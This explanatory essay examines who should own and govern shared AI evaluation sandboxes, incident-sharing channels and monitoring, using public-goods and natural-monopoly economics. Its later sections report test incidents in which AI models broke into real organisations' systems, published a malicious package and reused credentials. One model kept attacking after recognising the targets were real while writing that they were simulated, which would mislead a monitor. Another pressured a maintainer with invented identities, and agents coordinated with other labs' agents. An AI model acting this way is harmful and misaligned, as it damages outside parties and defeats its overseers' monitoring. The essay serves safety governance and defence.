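# Collective governance of shared AI evaluation, incident-sharing and monitoring infrastructure

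## The three kinds of infrastructure and the question of who should run them

AI safety infrastructure consists of the software, machines, data, staff and agreements that people use to test AI models, warn one another when something goes wrong, and monitor models in use. Much of it serves several developers (companies that train advanced AI models) at once. An evaluation sandbox is a computer environment where testers can run a model without letting it affect outside systems. An incident-sharing channel lets developers and others tell one another about failures, threats and near misses (events that could foreseeably have become incidents but did not). Monitoring infrastructure consists of the systems, data feeds and staff that people use to watch how models behave, how customers use them and what developers do with them.

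Private firms, government bodies and nonprofits run these resources today, on varying terms. Because several developers and many other people depend on the same few facilities, it matters who owns them, who pays for their upkeep and who sets the rules.

### One model's path

At least two outside organisations have tested how well GPT-6 Astra, a model from the American developer OpenAI, can break into computer systems. The British government's AI Security Institute built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in consultation with the country's National Cyber Security Centre, and let the model attack it. The institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run. Irregular, a private security firm, ran three other test suites. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that on one suite the model had a success rate of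 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, compared with 14% and 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Tests of this kind run in a sandbox to keep the model off live networks. In the AI Security Institute's version, the model itself runs outside the sandbox. When it asks to run a command, a separate program called Inspect passes the command into the sandbox, which is meant to contain any damage. *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*, the institute's account of the system, describes three kinds of restriction: limits on the tools the model may use, barriers between the sandbox and its host machine, and controls on contact with outside networks, including the internet.

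British taxpayers fund the institute through DSIT, the ministry for science and technology, which plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. The institute gives its sandboxing tools away, and it has helped its American counterpart CAISI and the evaluation groups METR and Apollo Research adopt them. A private vendor's users are its clients, and a mistake in one environment can affect all of them. For example, Constantin (2026) reported in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular's tests led to break-ins by models from four developers.

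The owner of a sandbox decides what happens inside it, but the developer decides whether to provide a model for testing and in what condition. For example, the institute tested GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards switched off, which an outsider could hardly have done without OpenAI's help.

Now suppose a tester finds a jailbreak, an input that gets the model past its safeguards. Other developers' models may have the same weakness, and OpenAI can warn some of them through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit. Under a March 2025 agreement, six companies (Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) tell one another about weaknesses, threats and dangerous capabilities. They have already exchanged repositories of jailbreaks, according to the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum built the channel for its members,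 who fund it through their fees and have representatives on the board that oversees the Forum, according to the Forum's *Our mission*. Developers outside the Forum have no seat on that board, but the Forum intends to try sharing information with some of them.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) describes incident reporting as a one-way notice to an authority, triggered by a specific event and usually required by law. Information sharing, by contrast, runs in every direction and depends on trust. A near miss will often fall below the threshold for a formal report, so without a voluntary channel, other developers may never hear of it.

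Models need monitoring once people are using them, and the developer does most of it. The developer holds the usage records, builds and pays for the detection systems, and gives outsiders access by invitation. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had started to give a team from METR, a nonprofit, the kind of access an employee has, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. Anthropic also pays the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced that arrangement in September 2026, it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

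A developer that chooses, pays and can dismiss its evaluator has some influence over it. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a public letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, addresses this problem. Its signatories, more than a hundred researchers and practitioners, want evaluators that developers neither own nor govern, that have no other significant business with developers, and whose pay does not depend on what they find. Under these conditions, a developer could still pay its own evaluator a flat fee.

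Of the three resources, developers share monitoring the least. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes the closest thing to a common facility so far, a pilot in early 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models so that a single evaluator could assess the risk that AI agents working inside these companies would pursue aims of their own. The assessment window was four weeks.

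### Two kinds of control

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, the power to choose what to test and how, from infrastructure authority, control over the computing power, data, money and model access that the test runs on. Different groups can hold these two kinds of authority over the same test. The paper covers twelve African evaluation projects and three joint exercises by an international network of government AI safety institutes. For one exercise, Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led that exercise and its main testing, and there is no record that Kenya ran a model. Across the African projects, groups that designed their own evaluations but did not control the infrastructure reached at most partial independence.

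Twelve projects is a small sample, and public documents may omit some of the work done. Still, the distinction is useful well beyond Africa. When OpenAI decides on what terms the British institute may test its model, it holds some infrastructure authority over a sandbox it neither built nor paid for. Anyone who proposes to "share" a facility has to specify which of the two powers they would share.

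### Regulatory sandboxes and computing power

The word "sandbox" also has a legal meaning. A regulatory sandbox is a legal arrangement in which an authority advises a company and lets it try out a product under supervision. Britain's financial regulator opened one in 2016, and the EU's AI Act provides for them too. A regulatory sandbox need not include an isolated machine, so a company could take part in one while running its safety tests in an evaluation sandbox elsewhere.

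Computing power is harder to separate, because all three resources use it. Adan and colleagues count it as part of evaluation infrastructure, along with access to models, test data, software tools, and the funding and agreements that sustain it all. The AI Security Institute's *Releasing AISI's Engineering Playbook* divides the work into five layers. Two are largely about machines: the platform researchers work from and the supercomputers that run the largest models. The other three are the testing framework, the isolation of the tests, and the link through which an organisation controls and audits its calls to outside models. The institute says every team that attempts serious evaluation builds much of this from scratch.

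Cloud companies sell computing power by the hour. One hour on a given chip is about as good as another, and a customer who needs twice as much can rent it without anyone else's cooperation. But an evaluator needs somebody's consent to access a developer's internal model or receive a competitor's warning about a jailbreak, and renting more chips does not provide that consent. An argument that works for computing power may therefore fail for the resources that run on it.

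### Rival and excludable

Economists sort goods by two properties. A good is rival if one party's use leaves less for others. It is excludable if someone can keep others out at reasonable cost.

Paul Samuelson drew the first of these lines in 1954, in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure*. For a private good such as bread, the total X is the sum of what each person eats:

X = x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ

For what Samuelson called a collective consumption good, each person has the use of the whole amount:

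x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ = X

This changes how much of the good is worth producing. Another loaf of bread is worth baking if a single buyer values it at more than it costs, whereas more of a collective good is worth producing if the combined gain to all its users exceeds the cost.

Suppose it costs a developer $100,000 to investigate a failure and write it up, and the lesson is worth $40,000 to each of six developers (these figures are invented). The lesson is worth $240,000 in total, but no developer acting alone would pay for it. Each does better to wait for another to do the work. This is free-riding, which means benefiting from a shared resource without contributing to it. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, argues that markets may supply too little AI safety in general for the same reason, because a company bears the whole cost of its precautions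 and captures only part of the benefit.

James Buchanan described an intermediate case in 1965, in *An Economic Theory of Clubs*. Members of a swimming club can share a pool and keep everyone else out. Each new member lowers the others' share of the cost but, past a certain number, makes the pool more crowded. The club should stop admitting people when the harm from added crowding outweighs the savings from a newcomer's contribution.

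Fisheries and irrigation systems fit neither account, since it is hard to keep people out and easy for people to use them up. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom, working with Vincent Ostrom, put them in a separate class called common-pool resources. She treated both properties as matters of degree. Combining the two properties gives four classes, and each class includes parts of the three AI resources.

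| | Easy to exclude others | Hard to exclude others |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private goods: bread; an hour on a staffed test range; a day of an evaluator's time | Common-pool resources: ocean fish; members' attention to incoming warnings; the time of people who maintain free software |
| **Non-rival** | Club goods: academic journals; a warning that only members receive; a held-out test set | Public goods: a stable climate; free sandbox software; a published lesson; the safety of bystanders when monitoring stops an attack |

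The British institute's sandbox combines two kinds of infrastructure. Anyone can copy the software without leaving less for others, but the staff who run Zero Energy can do only a limited number of tests each week, so time spent on one developer's model is unavailable to another. The Frontier Model Forum's channel is similar. A warning loses no value when a sixth company reads it, but readers have limited attention, and any member can use up more of it by sending more. The Forum itself worries about "over-sharing that burdens participants with low-value noise", which is comparable to overgrazing a shared pasture. In monitoring, an evaluator's time is a private good, but the resulting risk report becomes a public good once it is published.

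A held-out test set is harder to classify. Testers keep its questions secret from developers so that nobody can train a model on them. It resembles a club good because many models can take the same test without using it up. But it is also slightly rival, because each use is another chance for the questions to leak, and a leak makes the test much less useful to everyone.

Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*, takes a general form of this point from Ostrom and her co-author Charlotte Hess. Copying a dataset does not diminish it, but somebody has to host, document and maintain it, and that labour is limited. Free software becomes outdated if nobody maintains it, however many people have the right to copy it.

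Whether a thing is excludable is also partly a matter of choice. The same lesson is a club good while a confidentiality agreement covers it and a public good once it is published. Some lessons are instructions for getting past safeguards, so there can be a safety reason to restrict access, even though lessons can be copied freely and publishing them all would get the most use out of them. The Frontier Model Forum, for example, plans to share with a wider circle certain tools that it considers too sensitive to release to the public. Somebody then has to decide who gets access.

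### The possible answers

A good's class suggests what is likely to go wrong with it, such as crowding, free-riding or the exclusion of people who could have used it without burdening anyone, but it does not determine who should run it. Garrido-Merchán states explicitly that a commons is distinguished by a group holding the decision rights together, and that how rival the resource is affects only how hard that arrangement is to sustain.

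Under market allocation, owners sell the resource, or access to it, at prices and on terms they agree with each buyer. Under an equal-share rule, each party gets an equal share of ownership, access, votes or cost, and the rule must specify which. Under collective governance, those who depend on a resource use agreed procedures to decide together on its rules, access, upkeep and sanctions. Ostrom studied groups that did this and listed principles that the long-lasting groups tended to share.

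A fourth possibility is public provision, in which a government builds or funds the resource and sets the terms of use. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues for publicly funded evaluation institutes, modeled on the American standards agency NIST and legally protected from the companies whose systems they test. Such an institute might serve every developer without giving any of them a vote. Collective governance would give developers a vote, but the difficulty is that others also depend on the tests.

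## What it means for a resource to be indivisible

One argument for giving users joint control of a facility starts from the claim that the facility is worth much more whole than in separately controlled parts. This is true of only some AI safety infrastructure, so "indivisible" needs a definition that not every facility meets.

Let v(A) be the value that a group of users, A, gets from a resource when the group holds and controls its own part. Let v(A ∪ B) be the value that A and a separate group, B, get together from the undivided whole. Splitting the resource between them destroys value when

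v(A ∪ B) > v(A) + v(B)

The political scientist Margaret McKean, who studies shared forests and pastures, illustrates indivisibility with two people who own a typewriter and chop it down the middle of the keyboard. If the typewriter was worth $200 to the pair and each half sells for $10 as scrap, the split costs them $180, or 90% of the value. A resource is indivisible when splitting it destroys a large fraction of its value. There is no natural cutoff, so two people could agree on the fraction and still disagree about whether the resource is indivisible.

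Game theorists use a weaker condition called superadditivity, which requires a combined group to achieve at least as much as its parts would separately, rather than more. *Coalitional Game Theory*, by Jackson, Leyton-Brown and Shoham, says this condition is justified when groups can always work without interfering with one another. At worst, the combined group can carry on as two. A sack of rice meets the condition even though it is divisible, since two half-sacks are worth as much as one sack. Showing that developers would do no worse by pooling a resource is therefore little evidence that the resource is indivisible.

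Groups sometimes achieve less together than apart. Strass (2023), in *Cooperative Games*, gives the example of programmers who use the text editor emacs and others who use its rival, vi. Each group can finish its own part of a job in eight hours, but a merged team achieves less than the two groups did separately. The value of the whole therefore depends on how well its users work together, and anyone who assigns a high value to v(A ∪ B) is assuming that they have a workable way of running the shared resource.

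### When one facility is cheaper than several

In other cases each group could have a complete facility of its own, and the only thing wrong with that is the bill. Economists call this situation a natural monopoly. Joskow (2007), in *Regulation of Natural Monopoly*, gives the condition. If C(q) is the cost of producing a quantity q, one facility can supply the total Q more cheaply than k facilities when

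C(Q) < C(q₁) + C(q₂) + … + C(qₖ)

Suppose every facility costs F to build and c for each test it runs. One facility then costs F + cQ, while k facilities cost kF + cQ, so duplication wastes (k − 1)F. If users get the same benefit from the tests either way, this is the value condition again. Count v net of cost, write C(A) for the cost of serving group A, and

v(A ∪ B) − v(A) − v(B) = C(A) + C(B) − C(A ∪ B)

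The loss from splitting equals the extra cost of the second facility.

A cost advantage of this kind can disappear as demand grows. In Joskow's example, C(q) = 1 + q², average cost is lowest at q = 1 and rises after that. A single facility remains cheaper until demand reaches √2, or about 1.41, because a second one adds its own fixed cost. At a demand of 2, one facility costs 5 and two cost 4. Similarly, a single evaluation facility could make sense while few models need testing but become a wasteful bottleneck once many do.

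Facilities that do several kinds of work, such as testing models for both hacking and biology skills, are harder to judge. Sharkey (2018), in *Subaddivity*, points out that economies of scale are neither necessary nor sufficient for a single such facility to be cheapest. It also matters whether the kinds of work help or hinder each other.

### Facility and access

The typewriter's owners would do better to divide its use than to cut it up. One of them could own it and rent time to the other. Or, McKean suggests, they could own it jointly and divide the hours, perhaps with a right to sublet or sell their share.

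Elinor Ostrom distinguished resource systems from resource units in *An institutional approach to the study of self-organization and self-governance*, a chapter of her 1990 book *Governing the Commons*. A resource system is the stock, such as a fishing ground, a bridge or a mainframe computer. Resource units are what people draw from it: tons of fish, crossings, processing time. Many people can use the system at once, but no two can use the same unit. For AI infrastructure, the system can more plainly be called the facility, meaning the test network or reporting channel, and the units can be called access, meaning the hours, runs or queries each party gets. *Private and Common Property Rights*, by Ostrom and Hess, lists the failure to separate system from units as one of three confusions in the long debate over private and common property.

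Access to a facility and its upkeep also raise different problems. Access resembles a private good, so an owner can price, ration or raffle it. Improvements to the facility benefit every user, including those who paid nothing towards them, and Ostrom sees as much temptation to free-ride on upkeep as on public security or weather forecasts. The problems are connected, though, because users who think access is allocated unfairly may stop contributing to upkeep.

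### Four reasons a split might lose value

The simplest reason a resource is indivisible is a large fixed cost. A realistic test network takes specialist staff and months of work to build, and each duplicate repeats the expense. But a rich enough developer can pay for its own, in which case the duplication wastes only money.

Dividing evaluation among laboratories can also make results hard to compare. Irregular and the British institute tested GPT-6 Astra on different tasks and under different conditions, so little can be learned by comparing their results. Six models make 15 pairs to compare. If two laboratories with different methods test three models each, only 6 of those pairs remain comparable. However, the laboratories need only a common measure. If they used the same tasks, settings and scoring rules, they could work in separate buildings under separate owners.

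Some knowledge also becomes more valuable when people pool it. McKean describes fragile land where the total yield is fairly steady, but nobody can predict which section will be productive in a given year. People who share the whole area can decide together which sections to use, while the owner of a single tract may lose everything. AI developers are in a similar position, since none of them knows whose model will be the first to fail in a new way.

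Pooled records can also contain patterns that no single part contains. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, gives the hypothetical example of retailers whose AI sales agents set prices in one online marketplace. Each agent learns independently that rivals match its price cuts and often follow its price rises. Prices settle well above the competitive level, and investigators have no messages between sellers to find. Detecting the matching rises requires monitoring the whole marketplace, unless someone notices the logic in an agent's own reasoning. Reid and colleagues find the same difficulty in testing. No participant can evaluate the combined system alone, because it cannot see inside the other organisations' agents or simulate them accurately. They propose a shared test environment with shared results.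 For monitoring, each organisation could keep its own logs, provided that investigators can combine them.

The last reason is that some failures reach every user. In another hypothetical from Reid and colleagues, an attacker compromises a popular server that provides tools for AI agents, and within hours the same malicious instructions are running at dozens of organisations that have no dealings with one another. All the users therefore have a stake in how the server is run. But the risk of such failures is at least as good a reason for having several facilities as for keeping one whole.

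Suppose, for illustration, that each facility has a 10% chance of a serious breach each year, independently of the others. If four developers share one facility, there is a 10% chance that a breach hits all four. If each has its own, that chance falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one developer is hit rises to 34%. The expected number of developers hit is 0.4 in both cases. Sharing is better if the pooled money buys stronger security or if a single breach anywhere would be a disaster, while separate facilities are better if the main aim is to avoid all four being hit at once.

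Dividing ownership of a resource does not contain harm that spreads beyond its users. In McKean's example, a landowner who fells an uphill forest ruins the soil of the farms below. The neighbours could negotiate contracts with one another, but she expects that beyond some point joint rules become easier than one-on-one deals. Six developers would need 15 such contracts to cover every pair, and twelve would need 66. They would have to share rules on containment, but each could still own its own sandbox.

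### How contributions combine

Whether users will pay for a shared resource voluntarily depends partly on how their contributions add up. The economist Jack Hirshleifer distinguished three cases in 1983. Take three contributors who put in 2, 3 and 7 units of effort:

- **Sum:** everyone gets the total, 12.
- **Weakest link:** everyone gets the smallest contribution, 2, as when each person maintains one stretch of a flood barrier.
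- **Best shot:** everyone gets the largest contribution, 7, as when several teams look for one cure.

Free-riding should be least common in the weakest-link case, where a contributor who skimps lowers their own result too, and most common in the best-shot case, where one person's success makes everyone else's effort unnecessary. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested this prediction with players who moved in sequence, and the results strongly confirmed it.

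The four grounds match these cases roughly as follows.

| Ground | How contributions combine | Expected free-riding |
|---|---|---|
| Large fixed cost | Best shot: one good facility can serve everyone | Greatest |
| Comparable results | Weakest link: the sloppier test limits the comparison | Least |
| Pooled knowledge | Roughly a sum, though repeated reports add little | In between |
| Failures that reach everyone | Weakest link: the least secure operator sets the level of safety | Least |

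The match is loose. Once several developers agree to build one facility, their payments add up, so a best-shot problem becomes a summation problem. Blomquist and colleagues likewise treat the development of safety assessment standards as a summation problem, because it needs broad participation; the weakest-link problem arises later, when laboratories apply the standards. The prediction of little free-riding also assumes that contributors who skimp suffer enough of the consequences to deter them, which may not be true of a developer whose escaped model mostly damages other people's computers.

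### Four hard cases

**Computing hours** are divisible for most purposes. Half the hours do about half the work, so the value of two separate shares, v(A) + v(B), is close to their combined value, v(A ∪ B). The exception is a job with a minimum size, such as a model that needs a whole cluster of chips at once and cannot run on two half-clusters whose owners refuse to cooperate. Even then, a single owner of the full cluster can sell time on it.

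**Open-source test software** doesn't need to be divided, since groups A and B can each have the complete program. But if each group edits its own version, they duplicate the maintenance work, and their results may stop being comparable. A shared version with a maintainer would solve both problems, and no one would need to control who uses the program.

A **secret question set** is harder to classify, because it matters whether the holders split it or copy it. Suppose a set has 1,000 questions and a model gets about half of them right. The margin of error on its score is about 3 percentage points, compared with a little over 4 on a random half of the questions. Splitting the set therefore makes scores somewhat less precise, but if one half leaks, the other stays secret. Giving both groups the full set preserves the precision but creates a second place from which all the questions can leak.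 If each holder has a 5% chance of leaking them, the risk nearly doubles, to 9.75%. So the questions are fairly divisible, and the reason to have a single holder is secrecy.

An **isolated network for cyber tests** comes closest to the typewriter. An attacker typically breaks into one machine, finds a password there and uses it to reach the next. Cutting the network in two may remove that route, and then neither half can test whether a model would have found it. Unlike a typewriter, though, a network that exists in software can be copied, so each developer could run a complete one. This would require more staff, give models more places to escape from and let more people know the solution. Whether these drawbacks are serious enough to justify sharing one network may change as testing grows.

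### The central argument and its gap

The argument from indivisibility to collective governance has four steps:

1. The resource is worth much more whole than in separately controlled parts.
2. Markets and equal-share rules both hand out a resource in parts.
3. So markets and equal-share rules both destroy much of its value.
4. Therefore, those who depend on the resource must govern it collectively.

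As the hard cases suggest, step 1 holds only for some resources, and only up to some level of demand. Step 2 is wrong because access to a facility can be divided while the facility stays whole. A market can sell hours on a test network without selling the machines, and an equal-share rule can give every developer the same number of hours or votes. Collective owners can use both methods. McKean reports that all Japanese fishing cooperatives, and some Swiss alpine commons, let members trade their shares while the group keeps the resource intact. She classes such arrangements as shared private property, alongside business partnerships and joint-stock companies.

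Even if steps 1 to 3 were true, step 4 would not follow. Public provision also keeps the facility whole, and so does a single owner who rents out access, as one of the typewriter's owners could. Indivisibility is a reason to prefer any of these arrangements to splitting the facility, but it doesn't favor one of them over another.

Economists have long started from a similar premise and reached a different conclusion. In Joskow's account, the usual American response to natural monopoly from the late nineteenth century was to regulate a firm's prices and keep competitors out. Since the 1970s, governments have cut back such regulation. In several industries they have kept it for the core network but opened the services that run on it to competition. The equivalent for AI would be one regulated test facility that competing evaluators pay to use. Ostrom also did not think that self-government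 followed from the nature of the resource. In her chapter, she treats the firm and the state as two accepted solutions and asks how some groups manage without either.

To close the gap, a defender of collective governance has to compare ways of running the whole. Let V be what the undivided facility would be worth under ideal management, and let L be the value that a given arrangement loses through overcharging, favouritism, neglect, quarrels or delay. Collective governance is the best way to keep the facility whole only if

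L(collective) < L(single owner) and L(collective) < L(state)

It must also beat a split, which requires V − L(collective) > v(A) + v(B). Rival developers who argue for long enough could fail that test, even with a facility that is extremely valuable on paper. (Someone might hold instead that people have a right to a say in whatever they depend on, however well an owner runs it. That is a respectable position, but then indivisibility is doing little of the work.)

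The comparison depends on three further premises. One is that a single owner would gain by running the facility in ways that harm its users or outsiders, and that neither contracts nor regulation could prevent this at a reasonable cost. For example, an owner that trains its own models might favour them, and one that bears little of the damage from an escape might spend too little on containment. The defender needs a matching premise about governments, which may be slow, underfunded or subject to political pressure.

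Another concerns **exit**. If dissatisfied users can easily leave, an owner has to treat them well, and they have less need of a vote. According to Joskow, Alfred Marshall doubted in 1890 that a pure monopoly could last very long or charge much above competitive prices without attracting rivals. Indivisibility does help the argument here, because a group that leaves gets only v(A), the value of what it can do alone. An owner can therefore charge the group up to the difference between v(A) and what access to the whole is worth to it. The more value a split would destroy, the weaker the threat to leave. Exit is still possible where a second complete facility is affordable.

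The remaining premise is that joint control by those who depend on the facility would catch and correct bad decisions better than an owner's customers, a regulator or voters could. This **accountability** premise is the hardest to establish for AI testing. Farmers who share an irrigation canal all want water from it, but a developer does not always want a demanding test of its own model. If six developers have the only votes, they can hold the facility accountable to them all and still agree to drop the test the public most needs.

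## Evaluation sandboxes

Developers could share a whole evaluation sandbox or only parts of it, and the reasons for sharing differ by part. Testing an AI agent, a model that takes many steps on a computer by itself, requires a task, instructions, an isolated machine, network limits, live monitoring, logs and a way of scoring.

### How a test works

In cybersecurity, the task is often a capture-the-flag exercise. Testers hide secret text, the flag, on a machine in a made-up company's network, and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) advises testers to confirm beforehand that the task can be solved, because an agent that can't finish a task as intended will often look for another way.

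The instructions set out the goal and the scope, such as which machines the agent may attack. Anthropic wants testers to phrase the limits as orders ("You should not access the internet") rather than descriptions ("You do not have internet access"). If a description turns out to be false, the agent has a reason to treat whatever it finds as part of the exercise.

The agent's commands run on the isolated machine, and network limits determine what that machine can reach. By default, Anthropic allows one outside connection, to the model. It asks testers to verify this limit before every evaluation. It also wants them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox first, under close supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox.

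During the test, a monitor (another model or a set of rules) compares the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic with the scope. If the agent strays, the monitor should end the run and alert a person. Straying is hard to detect when the agent's job is to attack systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that existing security tools flag most of what an agent legitimately does in such a test, so a real problem is easy to miss.

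Logs record each step so people can later find what the monitor missed. Finally, the testers score the run, for instance by whether the agent got the flag or how many stages of the attack it completed.

### Which parts to share

Testers can duplicate most of these parts, but several become more useful when everyone has the same version.

| Part | Can each tester have its own? | What a common version adds |
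|---|---|---|
| Task | Yes, but each copy is another place it can leak from | Results that people can compare |
| Instructions | Yes, at almost no cost | The same scope for every model |
| Isolated machine | Yes, since good software is free | One repair fixes a flaw for everyone |
| Network limits | Each site has to set and check its own | An agreed standard and outside inspection |
| Live monitoring | The software, yes; skilled staff are scarce | More past failures to test the monitor on |
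| Logs | Yes | Rare failures show up sooner |
| Scoring | Yes | Results that people can compare |

None of this requires a single facility. The best argument for one is the rising cost of staff and computing power. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that tests of models' security skills are becoming too expensive to build as they use more computing power. Testers also often have to share one connection with a usage cap, so they run out of access to a new model before they can finish a thorough evaluation.

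Before a release, Irregular typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations on several models, which leaves little time to check the setup. A single facility would face the same rush before each release.

### The Irregular case

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Irregular was not involved in that attack. The news led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found a different problem.

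Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) covers 141,006 test runs in which its model, Claude, could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into real systems belonging to three organisations. All six runs involved a test environment from another company, Irregular. Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but neither company had noticed that the machines were online.

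Four of the six runs hit the same company because Irregular had invented a company for the exercise whose name happened to match a real web domain. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated company, it found the real one and broke in. It took credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. The model recognised that the company was real and continued.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in PyPI, the public library of Python software. The package was available for about an hour, and 15 real systems ran it. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's systems. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped after identifying the company as real.

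In August, while collecting transcripts for an independent review by METR, Anthropic found a batch that its first search had missed. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. SecurityWeek names Irregular as the builder of that environment too. The total was now four incidents in seven runs. Anthropic then widened its search to 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found nothing else as serious. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (2026) says that almost no other developer could run a search of that size.

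Anthropic also changed its mind about the cause. In July it called the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, since Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. For its September assessment, it reran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with clearer evidence that the systems were real. The model kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says its models were reckless and interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. A monitor that judges runs by the model's written reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model kept writing that the environment was simulated. Even so, Anthropic believes none of the incidents would have happened if the environments had been offline as intended.

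OpenAI (2026) gave its account on 4 August. In one test, its model had attacked a real website that shared a name with the fictional target, and had found and used credentials to operate the site. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Meta confirmed an incident in the same week. Google was the last to confirm one. According to Constantin, Bloomberg reported on 18 September, 50 days after Anthropic's first report, that Google had confirmed its Gemini model broke into three company systems in May.

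The companies agree about the open connection but differ on other points. Constantin writes that Irregular told all four developers in late July. OpenAI also says it heard from Irregular on 29 July, but Anthropic says it was the one to notify Irregular, on 27 July. Constantin dates the break-ins to May, while Anthropic's go back to January. Irregular traces the issue to a single test scenario, whereas Anthropic describes a different scenario for each of its first three incidents.

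Irregular also said it timed its post to follow comments from "all relevant customers". The post was online by mid-August, a month before Google's confirmation. On 7 August, Martin reported that an Irregular spokesperson declined to say whether the flaw had affected any other clients.

### Common rules or separate facilities

One argument for common rules among users of a shared facility is the delay in sharing information about incidents in late July. Anthropic stopped its own cyber tests on Thursday the 23rd and told Irregular about the incidents on Monday the 27th. OpenAI heard on Wednesday the 29th. Any other developer running tests in the same environment during those six days could have had the same open connection without knowing it. A rule requiring clients that stop a test for safety reasons to alert the operator and the other clients within a day would have shortened the delay.

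Each company is writing its own rules, so a vendor with several clients could have to follow a different set for each. Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow its list of practices. OpenAI said in August that it would review its approach to outside testing, and Irregular is preparing a white paper.

Developers may well disagree over internet access. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) quotes Dan Lahav, Irregular's chief executive, who wants tests to be as close as possible to the actual threat. That favors internet access, since real attackers use it. Anthropic's default is no internet access, though it will consider exceptions. The choice probably affects how well a model performs, so results from developers who choose differently would be hard to compare.

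Because the four developers depended on one vendor, a single mistake reached all of them, which is some reason to use separate vendors. But in the earlier breach example, separate facilities made a simultaneous failure less likely without reducing the expected number of failures. The victims here were outside companies, and it made little difference to them whether the models that broke in shared a test vendor.

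Separate ownership would not have been enough either. If Irregular had sold each developer a complete copy of the test to run on its own machines, every copy would have contained the same unlucky company name and quite possibly the same network settings. Different people have to design the environments for failures to be independent, but that makes the scores harder to compare. Developers could get some independence and some comparability by agreeing on the tasks and having separate teams build and check the containment.

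Constantin sees the case as a supplier management problem, and much of the evidence fits that view. Anthropic concedes that checking every route to the internet beforehand, or monitoring the logs live, would have helped reveal the problem sooner. Any client could have required either measure in its contract, without joint governance.

A contract between one client and one vendor doesn't reveal what happened in other clients' tests, and these failures were rare. Anthropic's first search found break-ins in 6 of 141,006 runs. If they were spread evenly, a tester with 10,000 runs would have about a two in three chance of seeing none. Pooled logs would raise the chance of finding one, provided somebody reads them. Irregular served all four developers and was better placed than any of them to see a pattern, yet by Anthropic's account it was unaware of the misconfiguration until Anthropic's review.

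### A publicly run sandbox

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had an incident that month. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cyber challenge across seven models. In ten of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used invented identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

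Unlike Irregular, AISI had deliberately given the models internet access so that they would have the tools a human attacker would have. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and acknowledged in its report that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task within the rules. AISI had no monitor on the evaluation itself, but a general security alarm picked up unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

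Mythos 5 acted outside the scope in 9 of its 43 AISI runs, a far higher rate than Anthropic found in Irregular's tests. The gap is weak evidence of a difference between public and private operators because the tests and counting methods differed. AISI gave every agent internet access on one hard challenge and counted every action outside the scope, while Anthropic counted break-ins across a wide variety of runs.

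The incident revealed a problem with testing several developers' models in one place. One agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found them. OpenAI adds that GPT-5.6 Sol reused a credential that another laboratory's agent had left in public. One developer's model had therefore affected the test of another's, which is bad for both measurement and safety. An operator that anticipates this problem can prevent it by isolating the runs from one another.

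AISI published its account on 4 August, a week after the alarm. It also paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on 1 October that most evaluation work could resume. By then the institute had, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, tightened internet access controls, introduced monitoring during runs and reassessed how it designs tests. AISI has also released Transect, a free tool that helps evaluators follow what an agent did and decide which parts to examine closely.

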